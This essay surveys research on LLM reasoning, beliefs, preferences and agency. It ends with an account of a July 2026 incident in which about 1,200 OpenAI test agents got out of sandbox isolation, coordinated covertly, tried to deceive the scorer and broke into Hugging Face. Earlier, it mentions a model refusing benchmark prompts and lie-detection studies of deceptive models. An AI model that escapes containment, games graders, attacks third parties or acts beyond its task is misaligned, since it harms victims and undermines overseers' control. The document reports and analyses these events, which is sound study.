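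Other researchers changed the rules instead of the numbers. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is written 13, because twelve is one nine and three ones. Van Duijn and colleagues report that LLMs did far worse at this kind of arithmetic than at ordinary arithmetic. They also describe a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so GPT-4 was relying on what sentences usually look like. Later reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the message is.

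Models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced, were much less affected by changes to problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The test is less strict than *GSM-Symbolic* in one respect, because the alterations didn't change the answers, so a model that recognised the original problem could still have recalled its answer.

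*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered the steps in a partial solution rather than the question. GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models stayed at 98–99% accuracy when steps were missing or unnecessary ones were added. When the partial solution contained a mistake, some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, corrected it and reached the right answer. A system that only continued the text it was given would have been more likely to repeat the mistake or build on it.

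Typos still reduce a strong model's accuracy more than one would expect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 97% of a sample of 100 GSM8K questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93% with "keyboard" errors, one of the two kinds of typo tested, and to 82% with the other kind. Averaged over four sets of questions, keyboard errors lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it answered directly and about 15 when it reasoned at length first. A person who can do the sums would mostly read past the typos, so even a strong model's procedures depend more on the surface form of the text than a person's do.

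### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The paper made headlines in *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their (human) agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

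On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Surprisingly, putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help, even though a model then only had to follow it.

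*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections to the Apple group's study. Models sometimes stopped partway through a long list of moves, with a note that the answer was being kept short, and the scoring program counted this as a failure to reason. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple group scored models as failing those puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials for firm figures.

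The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues stand by their other results. They reply that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first illegal move after about 40, long before reaching any limit on output length. Models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

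In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both sides' claims on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, to rule out the length of the answer as the cause of failure, and the model still broke down at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, because those puzzles have very few solutions. The results support Lawsen's objection to the Apple group's River Crossing test, but also the group's view that length alone doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures.

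A small, steady error rate is enough to make a model's success on the Tower of Hanoi collapse suddenly as disks are added. A model that knows the correct procedure and carries out each move correctly 99% of the time will solve five disks 73% of the time (0.99³¹), eight disks 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵) and ten disks practically never. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found abrupt collapses on nine puzzles in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They take an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching and expect real reasoning to fail gradually. But by the formula used above, which they also give, a careful reasoner with a 1% error rate per move would collapse too.

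A steady rate of slips can't fully explain the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, the same slip rate would have let it solve eight disks about two times in three, yet almost all the eight-disk solutions it tried in its reasoning were wrong. Larger towers must have made each move less reliable, perhaps because the model lost track of where the disks were. A person with a pencil might also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, but if given the instructions, would be unlikely to do worse than their simplicity suggests. The puzzles show that the models struggle to carry out long procedures exactly, though they may still have had a procedure to follow.

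### A board, a rhyme and a map of Manhattan

Behaviour alone often fits more than one explanation, so researchers have also looked inside networks. The best-known case, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, is a small network called Othello-GPT. Its makers trained it only to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's pieces. Its training data contained lists of moves but no boards or rules. The researchers could still read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if one piece had been flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

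The second step is stronger evidence than the first, because a decoder that reads a board from a network's activity might be computing the position itself. If editing the internal board changes the moves, though, the network must have been using it. Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that training on form alone can't produce a model of the world. It is less certain how far this result extends to language, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, and no amount of text does that for the world.

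In 2025 Anthropic researchers found activity in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that represented candidate rhyme words at the end of a couplet's first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the planned word or put in a different one, the model wrote a different line. A representation of how the line should end shaped the words leading up to it, which pattern completion, in the sense of the parrot argument, leaves out. But this goal is very small and lasts for only one line of verse, so the finding doesn't show that a model maintains a goal in the same way throughout a software project.

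Keyon Vafa and colleagues obtained less favorable results when they trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers forced unusual, valid detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In later work, Vafa's group trained networks on the orbits of planets. These networks predicted the paths accurately, but unlike Newton's laws, the laws of force implicit in their predictions did not carry over to new problems.

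The taxi network's map was a blend of common routes. It worked well enough on those routes that a passenger who took only ordinary rides would never have noticed anything wrong.

Vafa's group also found a likely reason for the difference between the Othello and taxi results. An Othello network trained on randomly generated games passed their tests of coherence, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random games cover the full range of legal play, while champions avoid bad moves and taxi drivers avoid bad routes. Van Duijn and colleagues infer that LLMs, which learn from what people thought worth writing down, probably end up with partly inconsistent representations of the world. That is a reasonable guess about base models. Reinforcement learning might improve these representations, because a model in training makes bad moves of its own and has to recover from them, but the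 taxi networks were not trained that way.

### What failures and successes can show

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question was confusingly worded, and a base model may fail it because it doesn't answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

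A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if nothing else about the test would have caused it. Claude 4.6 Opus lost half its score on the altered competition problems by refusing to work on them, which tells us hardly anything about its maths. The crossing puzzle with six pairs and a boat for three has no solution, so any model would have failed it. Phi-2 seemed unable to reason about new numbers until it could leave the arithmetic to a computer. But models still failed the eight-disk puzzle when experimenters removed the randomness from their choice of words, supplied the method, or asked for only a few moves at a time. Each change ruled out another explanation for the failure, and together they make a strong case that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text.

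It is just as easy to read too much into successes. Models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to use one, in ways that no person who could define it would. The taxi networks made almost perfect predictions even though their map was nonsense. A success is good evidence of an ability only if a model relying on recall and blending alone would probably have failed.

By that standard, Lawsen's 15-disk program proves less than it seems to. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of disks, and as Shojaee and colleagues at Apple point out, they probably appear in the training data many times, so a model could have written them from memory. The researchers give this as one reason for not allowing tools. They also argue that allowing tools would be like letting a student use software in an integration exam, which wouldn't show the teacher that the student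 understands integration.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoid the problem of memory with puzzles that are very unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Each puzzle hides a long, randomly generated formula that turns a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The model receives the terms of the formula found so far and a batch of new examples, and must find the next term. Each example has the structure

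output = (combined effect of the known terms) ⊕ (next term)

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two sides is 1. The model has to calculate the effect of the known terms, cancel it from every example, and then see which term would explain what is left. The known terms contain no hint about the next one, and the examples look more and more like noise to anyone who doesn't cancel the known terms first. More known terms mean more cancelling, but the method stays the same.

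Without tools, the models' chance of finding the next term collapsed as the formula grew, though the strongest models could handle larger formulas than the small ones. When the models could write and run code, their performance didn't collapse. The formulas were random, so the models can't have remembered the solutions and must have turned a description of an unfamiliar problem into a working program. Shojaee and colleagues had asked how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. Apparently a model can write such code, much as many people can explain long division better than they can do it in their heads.

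The collapse without tools counts against the claim that the bare network is intelligent. It matters much less to the claim that the agent system is intelligent, because that system includes the tools and would run the program. The collapse would still matter for the system in jobs that nobody can turn into a program, such as keeping track of a long negotiation.

### Recorded culture set to work

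Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, reject both the view that language models are parrots and the view that they are new minds. They start from the historian Jacques Barzun's 1959 distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence is the live, restless ability of individual people, while intellect is the knowledge that people have written down and organised, so that a mathematician, for example, doesn't have to begin from nothing. In their view, training compresses this record into statistical patterns, which gives the model intellect but not intelligence.

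A record on a shelf does nothing, so Shalizi and Farrell also compare LLMs to singers of oral epics. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics lasting for hours. The singers hadn't memorised the lines, but had learned stock characters, formulas and situations, which they put together afresh at each performance. Shalizi and Farrell think that an LLM does the same with mathematics, computer code and everything else that people have digitised. A harness then turns some of the LLM's text into commands and feeds the results back into the story. They see bad behaviour as the model slipping into another role found in the stories it was trained on.

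This account allows for much more than the parrot argument does. A singer who knows the formulas can produce a new song, and an agent that combines written ideas from distant fields can produce a new proof. It is harder to say what the account rules out. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, says that AI is not an individual intelligence in the making, and quotes Barzun's view that intelligence is a private possession that dies with its owner. By that definition, a network that anyone can copy could never be intelligent, whatever it did, so the definition can't serve as evidence.

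The account does suggest, however, that if agents run on recorded culture, their ability should depend on how thoroughly people have written about a subject, not on how hard people find it. A stochastic parrot should fail whenever a problem's wording is unfamiliar enough, while a general intelligence should be able to learn a subject that people have written little about. Several results fit the prediction about recorded culture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing, and the Apple group suspected that River Crossing was rarer on the web. GPT-4 decoded likely sentences far better than unlikely ones. Koplow's random formulas fit the prediction less easily, since nobody had written about them, but many textbooks contain the methods for solving them.

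Proofs of famous conjectures don't help much to decide between the storybook account and general intelligence, because human mathematicians also work by combining ideas that others wrote down. Reinforcement learning is a better test, because a model that practises against an automatic checker can, in principle, discover methods that are in no book. If the storybook account is right, practice should mostly make a model better at using what it has read. The two studies of post-training that Marks and colleagues cite conflict on this. Shalizi and Farrell would expect the trouble that LLMs had with rare encryption schemes, but not the small models' apparent success at chess puzzles.

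## Do stable beliefs and preferences guide what language models do?

The intentional stance might be a good way to predict an agent system's behavior even if nothing inside the system corresponds to wanting. List's account of agency requires internal states that correspond to wanting, and researchers have looked for evidence of them in the choices LLMs make and inside the networks.

### What would count as a belief or a preference

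A belief is, at a minimum, an internal state that carries information about how things are and that the system uses to choose its outputs. If someone changes the state, the behaviour should change to match. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets this standard, because editing one piece changed the moves the network predicted. A preference must meet the same standard, but it ranks outcomes instead of recording facts.

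Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating a model's internal state as a belief, including accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Each is a matter of degree. Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. Coherence means that a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true also marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and doesn't change its verdict when someone rephrases the sentence. Uniformity means that the same kind of state represents truth for cities, numbers and every other subject.

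The last criterion, use, is closest to what List asks for. In a hypothetical example, a user tells a model that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends the newspaper instead, that state was guiding its recommendation as a belief would.

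Uniformity is the easiest criterion to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because researchers would struggle to read a model's beliefs if the model stored them differently for each subject. But beliefs that are hard to read could still guide what a model does.

### Does predicting text require beliefs?

Some sceptics hold that an LLM can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth, at least some of the time, because this helps them reproduce. Similarly, a network that has to continue a chemistry textbook may do better if it tracks which statements are true. They conclude only that LLMs might have beliefs, and that experiments have to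 settle whether they do.

One objection is that a text predictor needs to represent what people write, which isn't always what is true. Many people write, wrongly, that bulls hate the colour red. A network that represented only what people say about bulls would predict this text as well as one that also represented the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann recognise a version of this problem. The true statements on any list of settled facts are also the ones that most Westerners believe, so a researcher who finds an internal state that matches the list can't tell whether it represents truth or common belief. Reinforcement learning weakens the objection for some subjects, such as programming, because whether a model's program runs doesn't depend on what people say about it.

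Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method for reading a network's beliefs with a probe, a small program trained to tell from the network's internal activity whether the sentence it has just processed is true. Their probes, trained on other subjects, sorted true from false scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences. The probes failed, but the network may still have had beliefs that they missed.

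Newer methods have the same difficulty. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to believe one thing and say another. The three detectors that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. The fourth, which read the chain of thought, still did well, partly because Cooney had used the chain of thought to verify the models' beliefs.

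### One number behind sixteen answers

Another approach is to test whether a model's answers are consistent with a single underlying belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine LLMs 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. The models answered 16 questions about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to test the patient.

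They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in that case, and that the chance p of a "yes" to each decision depended on it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

α sets how high the belief has to be before the model tends to say yes, and β sets how sharply it switches. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

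Some of the questions described the same decision in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability is above a third, to take a bet that wins two points or loses one, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. In all three cases, it should act when the probability is above one third. The weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and they often required a higher probability to bet. These differences were mostly absent in the strongest models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise found that larger models' stated beliefs pass consistency checks more often.

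These results count against the idea that an LLM just says whatever suits the wording of the question. But the researchers inferred the number z from behaviour rather than finding it as a state in the network. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The beliefs were also less stable than the high scores suggest. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. What a model "believes" about a patient therefore depends partly on its training and the patient's record, and partly on how it happened to reason that time.

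### Reading a belief and changing it

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a false suggestion. In one prompt, they wrote that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX (it was Nissan), and asked who manufactured it. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer.

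To read the competing beliefs, the researchers copied the network's internal activity at one point in the reasoning. They then ran the same model separately on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the copied activity in place of the "x", and let it continue. If the continuation was about Nissan, Nissan scored 1 at that point; otherwise it scored 0. They repeated this across many points and layers, averaged the scores for each answer, and subtracted the false answer's average from the true one's, so a positive result means the true answer dominated.

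| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| An instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| An instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

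The numbers are medians over 300 questions. An encyclopedia moved both models further towards the false answer than an anonymous Reddit post did, which is expected if the scores measure something like belief. The models' final answers also followed the scores. A second task, working out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", gave weaker results in the same direction.

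Yalon and colleagues then changed the supposed belief. They took internal activity from which they could read only the answer the model had not chosen, and added it repeatedly to the network's activity during the rest of the reasoning. Across the two models and two tasks, this shifted the gap between the two answers' scores in that answer's favour in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A shift counted even if the model's answer stayed the same.

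Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could monitor these states. Each model saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one answer had dominated its internal activity. It then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would get 33% of the labels right. Gemma got 39–48% right, while Llama got 46–54% right on the factual questions but only 34–35% on the pronouns. When the researchers added activity for the false answer to Gemma, without changing the text, it gave that answer the "high" label on 47% of factual questions instead of 17%. They took the test from a list of possible indicators of consciousness, but say passing it does not prove consciousness.

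By the standard set out earlier, the study is good evidence for something belief-like. The states varied with the information in the prompt, they predicted the answer, and changing them tended to shift the answer's score. But the method detects names rather than claims, and someone can have Fiat in mind while thinking that Fiat obviously didn't make the car. Averaging over all of the reasoning helps with this problem, as does the finding that a neutral mention of the false answer had little effect. A harder problem is that the reasoning repeatedly mentions both names, so the score may partly measure what the model is writing about. The study leaves a comparison with the written text for later work.

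### Rankings and cycles

Preferences are easier to ask about. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 LLMs pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to say which it preferred, A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the formula

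P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability. Two equally valued outcomes give 50%, and a difference as large as the combined spread gives about 84%. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

Suppose an agent system that books travel has cyclic preferences, choosing the train over the flight, the flight over the bus, and the bus over the train. No set of utilities fits these choices, because the train would have to score higher than itself. If the system will pay £1 to swap a ticket for one it prefers, a seller can exchange its train ticket for a bus ticket, then a flight ticket, then the original train ticket, leaving the system £3 poorer. Saying that the system wants to go by train doesn't help predict what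 it will buy, because that depends on which tickets it compares first.

Real models do have cycles like this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven open models and four kinds of question, the inconsistencies were larger than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

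Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. If the booking system picked at random from three rankings (train, flight, bus; flight, bus, train; and bus, train, flight), then two times in three it would choose the train over the flight, the flight over the bus, and the bus over the train. The number of rankings needed to explain a model's choices varied widely. For the car dilemmas, it was only one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly four for GPT-OSS 20B, but explaining Gemma's preferences among jokes took about three. These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who counted only outright cycles and whose most consistent models were much larger.

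The answer options researchers offer can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared 11 countries using a scale with no neutral option and again found that GPT-4o valued lives unequally. When the scale included a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Similarly, a person who has to choose between two identical socks may always pick the one on the right without preferring it.

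The bias could still be real despite the neutral answer. Developers train models to answer that all lives are equal, and a model might give that answer while a slight bias affects its other decisions. To find out, researchers have to look at what models do when nobody is asking about their preferences.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the ranking experiment on seven models. The fitted rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one it had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three LLM judges compared the entries without knowing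 which kind of outcome each was written for.

The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because work done after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against work done with the ordinary prompt. Work done when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. So a coherent ranking in a questionnaire may have no effect on how well a model works. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted choices in economic games from answers to questions and also found a mismatch between the two, which was most consistent for the model's own payoff.

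However, Zhou and Ackerman also found that when the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. So the models did respond to the expected effects of their work, at least when developers had probably trained them to avoid those effects.

In an example from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is under 40 million and to a bad one otherwise. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet. Most of the models tested gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold led to the good donation.

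In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but the tasks differ. Completing a transfer directly brings about the preferred outcome, whereas writing a better essay only makes an imaginary sponsor more likely to bring it about. Perhaps models act on a preference when one of the available outputs obviously satisfies it, but rarely when satisfying it would take sustained extra work. That would be a much weaker kind of motivation than an employee's wish for a promotion.

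### A character with access to the files

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot's behavior is best understood as role play, in which any beliefs and goals belong to the character. In one of their examples, a chatbot offers to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, without necessarily settling on one. If the user gives up and regenerates the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies.

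Smolin and Wilder's results fit this account, since a model that reasoned repeatedly about the same patient could reach different beliefs. Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment fits it less well, because the Assistant's preference for dice problems over requests about poison influenced what the model wrote in the user's voice. If the model were only playing the Assistant, that preference should not carry over when it writes as someone else.

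When a language model plays a character, the character's actions can have real effects, unlike an actor's on stage. If the model can run commands, it can delete real files. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the swindler was only role play. As long as the system keeps playing the character, anyone who has to predict or restrain it should treat the character's goals as they would an agent's.

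The difference becomes visible when the role changes. Someone who cares about customers' privacy will usually still care about it after their job title changes. Khan and colleagues asked LLMs to rate the same cover letters while playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and the ratings shifted for several of the cultural values expressed in the letters. These are small changes of role. If a few words can replace a character's goal, the character's past good behaviour is weak evidence of what the system will do after it reads an unexpected web page.

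### Are these systems stable enough to be agents?

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that language model agents are not normal agents. They write that we can say an agent plans or intends something only if we can distinguish it from its surroundings, recognise it as the same agent from moment to moment and across sessions, and describe it without contradiction. They think language model agents struggle to meet these conditions because an LLM keeps no record of earlier exchanges, draws its output partly at random, can answer very differently after small changes in wording, and receives and does everything through text.

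Their simplest case is an LLM that answers one prompt, with no memory or tools. There is nothing to identify as an agent except a question and an answer, and the same question may get a different answer next time. Adding a transcript makes the conversation more coherent, but they object that its continuity then depends on whoever edits the transcript.

That is still true of the network, but it is less of a problem for current agent systems. The Codex harness resends the history automatically, so continuity within a job doesn't depend on the user. This record is more fragile than human memory, since anyone who can edit the file can change it, but people with severe amnesia also rely on notebooks and are still considered agents. Randomness matters only if it changes the result. Two runs can fix the same bug with different commands, just as a person can take different streets to work.

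The strongest models have become less sensitive to wording, as Smolin and Wilder's three framings show, although typos still lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in arithmetic. The point about text is true, but it concerns how a system perceives the world more than whether it is stable. Perrier and Bennett also go too far when they say that language model agents struggle with every definition of agency, because the Codex loop easily meets Russell and Norvig's. Their argument is strongest when applied across sessions. Two copies of one model, given the same job on different days, may reach different beliefs and make different choices, and nothing requires the second to follow the first's decisions.

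People are inconsistent too. They spend more freely when they think of a purchase as a treat, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found the same in every LLM it tested. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. If such shifts in preference ruled out agency, most people wouldn't count as agents either. The human answers to Chawla and colleagues' car dilemmas also needed about 2.6 rankings rather than one, but they came from many people, so they don't show how inconsistent any one person is.

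Humans are inconsistent too, but unlike a language model, each person has one body and one memory that limit the inconsistency. Their hunger doesn't depend on how a menu is worded, and remembering yesterday's promise makes it awkward to contradict. Someone who has paid £3 over three swaps to get their own train ticket back will probably notice and stop. An agent system might also detect the pattern if its transcript included all three swaps. But if the seller offered each swap to a fresh copy of the system, no copy would have a record of the others, and the seller could keep charging for them.

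## What do the 2026 incidents of misbehaving AI agents show?

In July 2026, copies of an OpenAI model that were not supposed to know about one another found a way to keep a shared record. Over the next few days, hundreds of them used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They describe the agents as believing things, making plans and volunteering for risks. Whether these descriptions are literally true is the point in dispute, though it is hard to tell the story without them.

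### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, a model must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Many of the tasks are impossible, which ExploitGym's developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and some had budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

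On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a service that all the sandboxes used to install software, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

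Most of the messages were about ways to cheat. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online, and the next morning it found a flaw that let it read private files. Agents working on other projects then switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage joined, and about 700 took part in all. They had reached private databases and code by early on July 12, when most of them stopped running. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on July 19, the day agents gained control of one of the company's own research clusters.

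### Assignments, sacrifices and refusals

A second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent its notes to the second agent, which became the main organiser. The second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

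The agents claimed ownership of shared tools, asked each other to hold off and vetoed plans, with uneven results. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another got no reply from the owner of a shared file, so it looked up how a similar delay had been handled before, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it.

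Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's own run. Organisers looked for volunteers that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One agent promised to run an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and went ahead after another pressed it to keep its word. A different agent still had a very large budget but wrote that its own utility might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail gives up very little, so volunteering was less selfless than it sounds. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they didn't seem to take advantage of the others' work without contributing.

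Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part after seeing signs that some other agent was uploading malicious files to Hugging Face. In the investigators' paraphrase, it wrote that this was malicious activity it should avoid. OpenAI quotes others that refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some objected only to certain actions. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered warning a human, but none did.

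### The check that OpenAI never made

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned them full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to disguise where their flags had come from, replace the impossible programs with easier ones and find out how the scoring worked. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer did neither, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise any scores.

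The agents already had the answers. They were mostly after records stored at Hugging Face that might show them how to get an answer past the scorer. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying she had assumed they were after the answer keys.

False beliefs make good evidence because they let us tell whether a system is acting on what it represents or on how things are. A man who walks into the kitchen and picks up his keys may have remembered where they were, or may just have seen them. If he searches the kitchen for ten minutes while the keys are in the car, we can explain the search only by his belief that they are in the kitchen. Similarly, the real scorer never read the agents' records, so it can't explain why they tried to disguise them, but a representation of a stricter scorer can.

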